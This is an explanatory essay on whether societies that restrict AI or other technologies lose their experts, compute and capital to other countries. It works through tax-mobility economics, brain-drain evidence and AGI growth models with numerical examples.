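# Talent flight from technologically restrained societies once AI does cognitive work

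## Background: restraint, talent flight and the factors that can move

Technological restraint is a country or region's deliberate choice to forgo or limit a technology that others continue to develop or use. Talent flight, which economists usually call brain drain, is the departure of skilled people to places with better pay, freedom or tools. Restraint can cause talent flight. For example, a biologist whose field is illegal at home has a reason to work abroad, as does the company that would have hired her. Societies that restrain a technology have therefore usually risked losing some of their experts. AI that does cognitive work might let a country replace the work of experts who have left, but the machines and the money that pays for them can also move elsewhere.

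### Restraint and its price

Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), describes restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy called for something similar in 2000 under the name "relinquishment". Maas lists many historical cases of restraint, though many people find the idea implausible. Japan's Tokugawa shogunate banned firearms for 250 years. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Some restraint was a mistake, as in England, where people did not pursue mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

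The usual objection is that one country's restraint just leaves AI development to less scrupulous developers. Maas thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint, partly because technologies that nobody built are rarely remembered, but concedes that AI is a hard case. Some of the technologies that states gave up would have needed long, uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell in the meantime. AI makes money well before it is finished, so a country that gives it up will probably have neighbors that keep developing it and hiring people to work on it.

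Genetically modified crops show the loss on a small scale. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would stop developing them in Europe and move the headquarters of its plant science division from Limburgerhof, in southwestern Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. According to DW's *Giving in?* (2012), BASF had fought for 13 years to get EU approval for one starch potato, and German opposition was so strong that the test sites needed constant guards. The unit lost only about 140 jobs, many of which BASF planned to move to the US or to other divisions in Berlin and Belgium. European plant scientists worried more that young people might now avoid the field.

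Looser rules for laboratories might not have kept BASF. The company said it was leaving because of the market, and that it made no sense to invest in products for European fields when most consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept them. Friends of the Earth called the news a good day for consumers and farmers. For people who wanted Europe free of these crops, the departure was close to what the policy was meant to achieve, and the loss was whatever other work those laboratories might have done.

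Similar fears now shape AI policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that states should minimize rules on AI because outrunning rivals matters most. One of its examples is a 2025 submission to the US government by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The submission warned that if the country failed to meet AI's energy needs, its developers "may be forced to relocate overseas". The article rejects the view, arguing that racing without rules hands adversaries the same dangerous capabilities. A company asking for fewer barriers also has an obvious interest in mentioning that it could leave. Still, Anthropic's stated reason was energy, which constrains data centers much more than engineers.

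### Why the ability to leave limits policy

Economists analyze such threats in terms of mobile factors, which are inputs to production, such as workers, money or computing capacity, that can leave a jurisdiction when its rules become unwelcome. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith contrasted land, which nobody can remove, with "stock", or capital, whose owner is "properly a citizen of the world" and will take it abroad to escape a burdensome tax. Smith argued that because stock cultivates land and employs labor, its removal lowers rents and wages for the people who stay.

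Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2020), in *Taxation and Migration*, give a formula for how much a government can impose. Suppose it taxes high-earning foreigners at their own flat rate and wants as much revenue as possible, and suppose the foreigners respond only by coming or going. The best rate is then

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+\eta}$$

where η, the mobility elasticity, is the percentage by which the number of foreigners grows when the share of income they keep grows by 1 percent. For top-earning foreigners in Denmark the estimate is 1.6, which gives a rate of about 38 percent.

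If 100 such foreigners earn 100,000 each, the government collects 3.8 million from them at a rate of 38 percent. If it raises the rate to 60 percent and the elasticity stays at 1.6, about half of them leave and revenue falls to roughly 3 million. For 100 Danes with the same earnings, the elasticity is 0.02, so the same increase drives out about one of them and revenue rises to about 5.9 million. The formula puts the best rate for the Danes at 98 percent. That would be unreasonable as policy, since the formula ignores that people would work less, but it shows how much mobility affects the result. If the foreigners also make their colleagues more productive, the best rate for them drops below 38 percent.

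A ban on a technology or a cap on computing capacity imposes a burden much as a tax does, so the same reasoning applies. A government can place heavy burdens on factors that don't move. Small jurisdictions are easier to leave, and the elasticity falls toward zero as a jurisdiction grows toward the whole world economy. Restraint by Denmark alone is therefore more fragile than the same restraint by the whole European Union.

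The tax evidence should somewhat reassure a society that restrains technology about its own citizens. Among the top 1 percent of inventors, Kleven and colleagues report an elasticity of about 1 for foreigners and 0.03 for people in their home country. They also find no clear race to the bottom, since top tax rates have stayed fairly flat for two or three decades. But a tax doesn't stop people from doing their work, and a scientist who would accept a higher tax might not accept a ban on her research. Tax studies can't show whether she would. Capital is less tied to place than people are, so the same economists expect it to move more readily, and some now argue that automation will make it even more mobile.

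### What a country loses with its experts

In many poorer and smaller countries, between 10 and 50 percent of top academics, inventors, engineers and medical professionals already live abroad, according to *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review of studies that try to separate cause from correlation. The most direct loss is output and the tax revenue from it. After eastern European countries joined the EU and their graduates could work further west, labor costs at home rose by 7 percent and productivity fell by 6 percent, though the damage faded as firms adjusted. In Italy, a one-standard-deviation rise in the emigration of young, skilled people after a recession cut the creation of new firms by 4.8 percent.

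The tax loss is harder to estimate. Docquier and Rapoport (2012), in *Globalization, Brain Drain, and Development*, discuss an estimate that brain drain costs India's treasury 0.5 percent of GDP, or 2.5 percent of its revenue. That figure assumes that every Indian engineer abroad would have become an engineer and worked as one in India, an assumption they find disputable. Some would have earned less in another job, and others might have founded companies, in which case income tax would be the wrong measure of the lost revenue.

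Losses of research and teaching do their damage more slowly. In Docquier and Rapoport's model, a smaller share of skilled people reduces a poorer country's capacity to adopt new technology and a richer country's capacity to invent it. Shortages of teachers or engineers can be especially harmful because other people's productivity and training depend on them. Overall losses of skilled workers can be small even when many researchers leave. Around 2000, the 15 countries then in the EU had a net loss of only 0.3 percent of their highly skilled workers to the rest of the world. But among German-born people in either Germany or the United States, 18 percent of researchers in science and technology were in the United States, compared with 2.4 percent of all graduates. For Britain the figures were 29 and 4.8 percent.

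The countries that raised research spending most relative to GDP saw the smallest increases in scientists and engineers leaving for the United States, which suggests that people left because Europe had too little work for them. This matters for restraint because a society that bans a field deliberately removes the demand for its specialists.

Skilled people also help a country defend itself and bargain with others. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of why states take up inventions from abroad, argues that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable. If so, losing the people who can adopt it should weaken a country against its rivals. This is an inference from two separate lines of work, and Batista and colleagues do not review effects on military strength. They do find that emigration can weaken political accountability at home when the people who leave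 would have held leaders to account.

### Why brain drain is often less harmful than it looks

The prospect of emigrating also changes what people do at home. Between 2000 and 2006 the United States expanded its visas for foreign nurses, and 26,835 nurses moved there from the Philippines. In those years the Philippines licensed 113,775 new nurses, many of whom had trained in the hope of a visa and then stayed. Batista and colleagues report a similar effect in computing, where IT employment in India rose by 5.8 percent when migration raised the earnings of Indians in the United States by 10 percent.

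An example from Docquier and Rapoport shows how the prospect of emigrating can offset much of the loss of educated people by encouraging more people to study. In a generation of 100 people, 20 are educated. Half of the educated leave, and so do 10 of the other 80. That leaves 10 educated people among 80, or 12.5 percent, down from 20 percent. But if the educated had been no more likely to leave than everyone else, fewer people would have studied. They estimate that the educated share would then have been about 13 percent, so the higher emigration rate among the educated lowered it by only about half a percentage point.

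Emigrants also send money home, and their families spend some of it on schooling and small businesses. Some emigrants return. When an African scientist trained in the United States comes home, colleagues who never left publish 12 percent more, and Indian IT workers whose American visas had expired helped bring software work to India. Emigrants who stay abroad pass on knowledge too. In European data, a 1 percent increase in emigrants raised patent applications at home by 0.64 percent over the next two years.

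In the simulations that Docquier and Rapoport describe, brain drain hurts more countries than it helps, although the total gains exceed the total losses. Most of the countries that gained had few graduates to begin with and lost less than a fifth of them. Small countries do badly, with skilled emigration rates about seven times those of large ones. In rich countries, the prospect of emigrating adds little incentive to study, because moving abroad raises their graduates' pay by less.

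A society that restrains a technology may gain even less from emigration. A Filipino who trains as a nurse to work in America but never gets a visa can still work as a nurse in Manila. Someone who trains to build AI systems but stays in a country that forbids them can't use much of that training, and neither can an expert who returns. Emigrants would still send money home, but only as long as foreign employers pay well for human work. If AGI caps the value of that work, as some growth models imply, people would have less reason to emigrate and less money to send home.

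### What changes when AI does the work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. No system had reached it by late 2026. By then, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, but it performed unevenly in other professional work.

Such systems need compute, the computing capacity to train or run AI. Compute needs chips and electricity, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out in a comparison of seven countries. A government with substantial public compute can support research and independent testing directly, but most governments can't. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a world divided into a "Compute North" with chips for training AI, a "Compute South" with chips for running finished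 models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A country in the Compute Desert gives up little existing capacity by restricting data centers, though it may give up the chance to get any.

Siting is the choice of where to build a data center, which determines the laws and power grid it will depend on. Model access is the ability to use an AI model that someone else runs, usually over the internet and on the provider's terms. The provider can change those terms or end the service. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, avoids that dependence but still needs machines to run on.

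The first question is whether a country that restrains technology should still fear losing its scientists and engineers once AI does cognitive work, or whether the damage now comes from losing compute, capital, data-center sites and model access. The second is whether a society that has lost its experts can replace them by renting foreign AI. Foreign AI might do the experts' work well and still leave the country worse off, because the country would depend on a supplier it does not control.

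Much also depends on what the society restrains. If it limits domestic compute but buys AI from abroad, builders and investors have a reason to leave, but doctors and programmers keep their AI tools. It can instead bar AI from some kinds of work, such as medical diagnosis or teaching. People in those occupations then keep jobs that AI might otherwise take, while those who want to work with AI have a reason to go. A society can also refuse AI altogether. No foreign supplier can then cut it off, but it cannot rent AI to replace people who leave. Each expert's departure therefore harms it about as much as it would have before AI, while its rivals may no longer need as many experts.

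## Growth models: what a departing expert costs when compute can do the same work

What a country loses when an expert leaves depends on who or what could do her work instead. Until recently that meant another expert, who took decades to raise and train. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models the long run of an economy that has AGI and keeps adding compute. His model shows what each kind of human skill would be worth if computers could do the same work, so it also implies how much value a country would lose when someone with that skill leaves.

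### Which work AI takes over

The model starts from a list of every kind of work that the economy has a use for. People can do each kind, computers can do it, or both can. The amount of one kind of work that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. If matching an accountant takes 10^15 operations per second, then 10^16 operations per second do the work of ten accountants. An infinite α means that no amount of compute would be enough.

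Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for all work, which is his definition of AGI, and that compute keeps growing without limit. This AGI can do physical work, since computers can control machines, and it can also do therapy and nursing. A patient may prefer a human therapist, but Restrepo thinks that enough compute could make up for the lack of human contact, so the preference means a larger α. AI need not take over everything it can do, because for some work the compute would cost more than the people.

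Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its value will rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, advancing science, logistics and national security. Supplementary work is work that people value but that growth doesn't require, such as crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics. He offers these only as illustrations, since whether work is bottleneck or supplementary depends on what people in the future want.

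In the long run, AI does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. For example, if computers grew all the food and people produced all the energy, food production would grow with compute while energy production stood still. Extra energy would become more and more valuable, until it was worth moving some of the compute to energy production.

This seems to contradict David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, in which trading partners gain by each specializing in what they do relatively well. Restrepo answers that Ricardo's theory requires only one of the two partners to specialize. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods. Here the large partner is AI, which Restrepo calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

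### From multiplying to adding

Before AGI, people and machines make each other more productive. A standard formula calculates output by multiplying machines to the power 0.4 by labor to the power 0.6. Without people, the machines produce nothing, and each person who leaves makes the machines a little less productive.

Once compute does part of every bottleneck task, a person and a quantity of compute become interchangeable. Keeping the accountant at work frees 10^15 operations per second for something else. The economy then has a single pool of resources, consisting of its compute plus the compute that its people save. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the resources produce twice the output, so output is proportional to the pool:

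$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s CEU(s)\,H(s)\right)$$

H(s) is the number of people with skill s. Their compute-equivalent, CEU(s), is the compute needed to reproduce one of them at the work they can do that takes the most compute, which is also where they are most useful. A is the output from one unit of compute. This version treats all work as bottleneck work. If only people do some of the supplementary work, their contribution is a separate term, but it is worth less than the compute that could replace them.

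A worker earns A × CEU, the value of the compute she saves. Her wage stays above zero after AGI because that compute has other uses, but it no longer rises with output, which grows as fast as compute. People in supplementary work earn less than A × CEU, because at a higher wage it would be cheaper to automate them. Labor's share of income is at most the human share of the pool, and it shrinks toward zero as compute grows.

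That could take a long time. Restrepo puts the economy's present compute at about 10^21 operations per second and one human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the low end, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^25 operations per second, 80,000 times the economy's present compute. Restrepo's upper figure of 10^18 is for one brain, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, gives it as the total for all human brains, which would mean that computers had already overtaken humanity a thousandfold.

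### If a fifth of the experts leave

Restrepo does not discuss emigration, so this example is an inference from his formula, with round numbers chosen for the arithmetic. Suppose a country has one million experts, each equivalent to 10^16 operations per second, for a total of 10^22. If a fifth of them leave, the total falls by 2 × 10^21.

With domestic compute of 10^24, the pool was 1.01 × 10^24 and output falls by about 0.2 percent. With domestic compute of 10^21, the pool was only 1.1 × 10^22 and output falls by about 18 percent. To replace the missing experts, the second country would have to triple its compute. The same formula also shows what happens if compute leaves instead:

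| Domestic compute (operations per second) | Fall in output if a fifth of the experts leave | Fall in output if a fifth of the compute leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.2% | 19.8% |
| 10^21 | 18.2% | 1.8% |

The formula holds in the limit of abundant compute, so the second row is only illustrative. In his slides on the model, Restrepo states the condition that compute goes to infinity while the cost of automating each task settles at a finite level. A country with 10^21 would probably not have automated all its bottleneck work, so its output would still depend on experts in ways the formula leaves out.

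Most countries are far from reaching the first row. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's total AI compute was 10^22 in 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in chip capacity of about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the world's total would reach 10^24 around 2029, or later if growth slows.

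The figure of 10^16 per expert is also a guess. If each expert were worth 10^18, the compute-rich country would lose 10 percent instead of 0.2 percent. But recent evidence suggests a lower figure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of words) a day, and AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

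Even if OpenAI had all of the world's compute, 10^22, the middle estimate would put each researcher at 5 × 10^14 or less. The loss in the compute-poor country would then be under 7 percent. This assumes that expert-level AI will take no more compute to run than today's models. The example also counts only experts. Including ten million other workers worth 10^16 each would reduce the 18 percent loss to about 2 percent.

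When experts leave this kind of economy, output falls only by what they earned, though the government also loses their taxes. Nobody else's wage changes, because A × CEU doesn't depend on how many other experts there are. In the compute-rich country, output per remaining expert rises by about a quarter, since fewer people share the same compute. That holds only if the emigrants don't own the compute or take it with them.

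### When the experts are scientists

Restrepo also lets AI do science. Scientific work raises the general level of technology, Z, which multiplies everything the economy produces. In the long run

$$Z \propto \left(\lambda Q + \sum_{s} CEU(s)\,H(s)\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where the sum now covers only scientists, λ is the share of compute that goes to science, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Without AI, progress in such models depends on the number of scientists, and so on population. With AGI it depends on compute. If compute grows at a rate g, output grows at g(1 + 1/β), so with β equal to 1 and compute growing by 20 percent a year, output grows by 40 percent. Growth can stay fast while the population shrinks, but it doesn't explode unless compute does.

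The exponent can make the loss of scientists worse than the loss of other experts. If β is one half and emigration cuts the scientific pool by 18 percent, technology ends up 33 percent lower than it would have been, while a 0.2 percent cut leaves it 0.4 percent lower. These figures apply to a country that relies only on its own discoveries. It would lose less if it could also use discoveries made abroad.

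Technology also affects who wants to leave. In the version of the model without science, a given skill earns A × CEU in every country that has reached the limit with the same technology, however much compute each has, so an engineer could not raise her pay by moving between them. With science included, her wage is Z × A × CEU, so experts in a country that falls behind in technology earn less and continue to have a reason to leave.

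The growth a country forgoes by limiting compute could far exceed what it loses when experts leave. If one country freezes its compute while another adds 20 percent a year, the second country's output grows sixfold in ten years, even without any scientific progress. The first country would miss out on that growth even if every expert stayed.

### Before the limit

One of the two routes to the limit that Restrepo describes is a compute-binding transition, in which AI could already do the work but there isn't enough compute. The economy first automates the tasks that need the least compute. Workers who lose one task move gradually to tasks that haven't been automated, and total wages rise throughout. Restrepo finds that science should have priority for scarce compute, and adds in slides that heavy demand from a few valuable uses may keep AI out of the rest of the economy for a while.

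In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful but AI can't yet do some of the work, so people who can do it earn a premium. Firms adopt an algorithm as soon as it works, and when the last task of a skill is automated, the wage for that skill drops at once to A × CEU. Lichtenberg thinks 2026 looks more like this kind of transition, and points to construction workers on data-center projects, who earn about 32 percent more than those on other sites.

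In an algorithm-binding transition, a country can suffer badly from losing to emigration the few people who do what AI can't, but only until AI can do their work too. In a compute-binding transition, a country with little compute has lower total wages than its neighbors, which gives people a reason to leave until it gets more compute.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask how close to full automation an economy must come before experts stop being scarce. They rank tasks by the compute each one needs and assume that automation moves up the ranking over time. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Wages can rise forever if human tasks have no maximum complexity and enough very hard ones remain, but if there is a maximum, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse.

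The simulations cover four scenarios. In "business as usual", AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, and wages rise at about the pace of the past century. In the second and third, full automation arrives within 20 years and within five years, respectively. Output grows up to ten times faster than in business as usual, and wages collapse. In the fourth, AI automates a large batch of tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again. A country that let its experts leave during such a slump might need them back later.

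Wages can collapse in this model while people still do some tasks that machines can't. Past a threshold of automation, labor is so plentiful in the remaining tasks that one more worker is worth no more than one more machine. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a formula for a similar threshold in AI research. If a lab has L human researchers and enough compute to match X more, the human and AI contributions add up once AI can do a share X/(X + L) of the tasks. Below that share, the tasks that only people can do slow down the rest of the research.

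The compute-rich country in the emigration example has compute worth 100 million experts and only one million people, so its threshold is 99 percent. To see what happens below it, take an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the value that Tadepalli reports Korinek and Suh using. An elasticity below 1 means that tasks are complements. With a as the share of tasks that AI can do, Tadepalli's formula becomes

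$$R = \frac{1}{\dfrac{a^2}{X} + \dfrac{(1-a)^2}{L}}$$

If AI can do half the tasks, losing a fifth of the experts cuts output by almost 20 percent. If it can do 90 percent, the loss is still 12 percent, or 6 percent with an elasticity of 0.67. The loss drops to about a quarter of a percent only when AI can do 99 percent of the tasks, and even a vast amount of compute does not make up for a few missing abilities. By a looser measure of automation, Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

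The compute-poor country has a threshold of only 9 percent, because its compute can do the work of 100,000 experts and people do most of the work. The additive formula may therefore describe this country better than we would expect from a limit result. But Tadepalli assumes that AI is equally efficient at every task it can do, which favors this outcome.

### Three ways to hold back

A government that bars AI from bottleneck work makes α infinite by law. The work may be technically easy for AI, but only people may do it, so the older multiplicative logic returns. With a labor exponent of 0.6, losing a fifth of the workforce costs

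$$1 - 0.8^{0.6} \approx 12.5\%$$

of output, however much compute the country has. The workers who left had been earning 12 percent of output, so everyone else together loses about half a percent. That small total hides a large shift. The remaining workers' wages rise by 9 percent, while the owners of machines lose an eighth of their income. If human work and compute are stricter complements than this formula assumes, and compute is abundant, the fall in output approaches the full 20 percent.

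Barring AI from supplementary work does much less damage, because growth doesn't depend on that work. The ban also removes the cap on pay, since employers can no longer threaten to automate the job. Korinek and Suh study such "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. Slowing automation can also benefit workers considerably, but society gives up a growing fraction of its output.

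Bottleneck and supplementary work are hard to tell apart in advance. Restrepo classes policing as a bottleneck and judicial work as supplementary, but another economist might disagree. He doubts that work people value for cultural reasons, such as sport, could ever be a bottleneck. Even if everyone considered some form of art infinitely valuable, it would support growing wages for only a few people.

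A society that limits domestic compute but rents it from abroad has to pay the foreign supplier. Take the country with 10^21 again and call that amount of compute one unit, so that output is 11 units. When a fifth of the experts leave, output falls to 9. Renting two units of foreign compute brings it back to 11, but if the supplier charges what the compute earns, two units of output go abroad. The people who stayed have 9 units with or without the rental, and are no worse off than before the departures. Money that once went to resident experts, who paid taxes, now goes to a foreign company.

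Replacing its experts would cost the compute-rich country only 0.2 percent of output. But if it had no data centers and rented all 10^24 units of compute, about 99 percent of its output would go to the owners of foreign compute. Its residents could get some of that money back by owning shares in those companies. In Restrepo's model, income from compute goes to its owners, wherever the compute is located. Location matters more for taxes and for the risk that a supplier withdraws. That risk is greater before the economy reaches the limit, when rented AI may be doing work that nobody at home can do, and losing it could cost much more than the rent.

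A society that refuses AGI completely resembles the hypothetical "no-AGI zone" in Restrepo's paper. He argues that AGI can't lower total wages, because if it did, a representative group of workers could earn more by setting up such a zone and producing exactly as before. This assumes that compute and skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone must compete for it with a much richer economy. A country that already owns its farmland and power stations is better placed to do this than a commune that has to buy them.

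A society that refuses AI keeps its old wages while average pay is higher elsewhere, so some of its people will want to leave. Losing a fifth of its workforce still reduces its output by about 12.5 percent. But a specialist whose skill AI has taken over abroad may earn less there than at home, and foreign specialists in the same position might even want to immigrate.

### If physical work stays human

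AI may be able to do office work long before it can do construction work. Bara changes Restrepo's model to reflect Moravec's paradox, the observation that mathematics is easy for computers while walking across a cluttered room is hard. He cites estimates of 10^11 to 10^13 operations per second for reasoning by language models and 10^15 to 10^18 for skilled physical movement. In his version of the model, if one essential physical task has an infinite α, labor keeps a constant share of income, equal to the weight of physical work in production. The same happens if α is very large and compute stops growing.

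A numerical example in the paper gives physical work half the weight. AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years, and labor's share falls to 50 percent and stays there until machines can do the physical work, after 92 years. Those dates are not reliable. Bara cites the world's computing capacity as 10^22 operations per second but enters the same number in the example as operations per year. The correct yearly total is about 3 × 10^29, which shortens the 92 years to about six if nothing else changes. The example also assumes only half a million full-time workers, and a larger workforce would take longer to replace.

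The main result does not depend on those dates. If physical work stays human, a country should worry more about losing electricians, surgeons and power station engineers than about losing programmers. With half the weight on physical work, losing a fifth of its workers would cut output by about 11 percent, even with unlimited compute.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

Restrepo's formula also assumes that enough compute can stand in for any expert. The closest direct evidence comes from AI companies, which spend heavily on both people and chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper over that time compared with staff, and the study measured how strongly the companies shifted toward chips:

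$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

K is research compute, H is staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when the wage rises 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, compute and staff are substitutes.

Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. But as AI models grow, a realistic experiment needs more compute, so a company can buy far more chips and still run no more experiments. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers is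 useless without more experiments, and vice versa.

The data are too limited to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Both results could be unreliable if the true ratio changed, but a constant error in the ratio would not affect them.

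When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which by their definition makes compute and labor complements, even though they report similar findings in all their robustness checks. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on whether compute limits AI research as mixed.

In this study, compute is also laboratory equipment rather than a replacement for the scientist. If equipment and researchers are strict complements, a country that caps compute leaves some of its researchers idle. They would have a strong reason to leave, and losing them would do the country little harm.

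Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate how much research depends on people. If a company spends its money efficiently, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1 percent. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training AI models. By the multiplicative formula, losing a fifth of the researchers would cut research effort by about 7 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a labor share of about 70 percent for American research and development generally, which would make the cut about 14 percent. AI research may therefore already depend less on people than most science does.

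None of these figures measures how well AI labor replaces human researchers, and Tadepalli states that no such estimate exists. Growth models assume elasticities between 0.5 and 0.67, taken from studies of ordinary capital and labor. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which similarly points to an elasticity of 0.7 in American manufacturing because it knows of no good estimate for AI research, though manufacturing is a poor guide to research. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress, perhaps using AI labor to save money. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

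Averages may also understate the loss of the most important researchers. Tadepalli objects that in standard growth models, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same models let enough copies of a weak AI replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for research as a whole, though acceptable within a single task. Restrepo makes a similar assumption when he argues that enough compute can make up for any shortfall in quality. If Tadepalli is right, a country can replace most of its departing researchers by buying more chips, but to replace a few of them it would have to wait for a better model.

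## Economic and legal arguments: whether capital and compute become harder to hold

A country can replace departed experts with compute only if the compute stays, or if enough money stays to buy more. Economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that capital leaves more readily than people because its owners care a great deal about where they live and much less about where their investments are. Their essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, is mostly about inequality after full automation, when machines can do every kind of work. They expect capital to become even more mobile then, so a country acting alone could tax it less than it can today. The same argument applies to a cap on compute.

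### Why automation could make capital more mobile

Machines and buildings rarely cross a border. An owner who dislikes a country's rules stops investing there and builds somewhere else, so the speed of the shift depends on how fast capital grows. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital, K, in each of two countries, earns interest at a rate r in both and reinvests all of it. One country raises its tax, and she puts all new investment in the other. After t years she owns 2K(1+r)^t in total, of which K is still in the first country. The second country has twice as much as the first when her total reaches 3K:

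$$2K(1+r)^t = 3K \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln(1+r)}$$

At an interest rate of 5 percent, this takes 8.3 years. At 100 percent, the rate Trammell and Patel use to illustrate very fast growth, it takes about seven months.

The example leaves out depreciation, which speeds up the shift. Trammell and Patel cite an old rule of thumb that capital loses 5 to 10 percent of its value a year, and an estimate of 30 percent for GPUs, the chips that run most AI. Suppose the investor's wealth doesn't grow at all, but she makes every replacement for worn-out equipment in the second country. If δ is the rate of depreciation, the second country has twice as much as the first after

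$$t = \frac{\ln 1.5}{-\ln(1-\delta)}$$

years. That is 3.8 years at 10 percent and 1.1 years at 30 percent. Owners of AI chips can therefore abandon a country quickly even if the economy grows no faster than it does now. If they stop replacing chips there, half the value is gone in about two years. Buildings and power lines last much longer, so they do leave something behind.

Skilled labor also holds capital in place. A factory is useful only where people can build, run and repair it, and such people are scarce. Trammell and Patel write that once machines do that work, robot factories "can easily go anywhere", including places where nobody lives. At present, a country that loses its engineers may also lose the factories that needed them. Under full automation, factories could stay after the engineers left, but a country could no longer rely on its engineers to keep them there.

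Trammell and Patel add that capital might one day operate productively in international waters or in outer space, where no country has jurisdiction. They give no details, and this is the most speculative part of their case. The owner of a data center in orbit would still need chips, a bank and customers, all of which are on Earth and subject to some country's laws.

### What would still hold it in place

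Cui (2023), in *The Mirage of Mobile Capital*, argues that the importance of mobile capital in international taxation may be largely an illusion. Countries have to compete for machines and money because these can be in only one place at a time. But people everywhere can use the same patent, brand or software at once, so it can't leave one country for another in the ordinary sense. Such intangible assets make up as much as 70 percent of the value of listed American companies. When lawyers in New York assign a patent to a company in the Cayman Islands, the invention doesn't move, and the assignment matters mainly because of tax law. Cui also reports that econometric studies have found no evidence that countries compete for productive investment through their effective marginal tax rates, the rates on additional investment.

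AI involves both kinds of capital. A trained model is a file that can run in many countries at once, so if its developer moves its headquarters, the old country can still use the model unless someone withdraws access. A chip, by contrast, can serve only one place at a time. Cui accepts that physical equipment roughly fits the usual picture of mobile capital, because manufacturers can sell new equipment to users anywhere. Compute therefore fits that picture better than most of what large companies own.

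Some of a company's value depends on particular people. Cui points out that a company's organization exists in its managers, engineers and sales staff, and that a customer list has value only where those customers are. Full automation would make the company depend less on its staff, as Trammell and Patel expect, but its customers would stay where they are.

Compute also depends on electricity, chips and permission to build. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil, not the local workforce. Anthropic's warning about relocation was also based on energy. Trammell and Patel don't expect natural resources to hold automation back for a long time, since their owners receive only about 5 percent of world income. But a global average is a poor guide to whether a particular data center can get a grid connection. If it can't, the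 owner may have nowhere better to go, or may have to accept the rules of a country with spare power.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht uses rapid obsolescence to argue against unlimited accumulation of capital. If a GPU loses 30 percent of its value in a year and investors want another 3 percent for waiting, they will buy it only if it earns 33 percent. For capital to grow without limit, new machines would have to keep earning that much no matter how many already existed. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps when capital receives 70 or 80 percent of income, and people still do some useful work. Skilled workers would then still keep some capital from leaving.

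In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi objects that this analysis misses the point, because Trammell and Patel describe a world in which capital has already replaced labor. That is a reasonable reply about the end state, but Albrecht's model is more useful for a government considering a cap on compute in the next few years, which has to deal with the transition.

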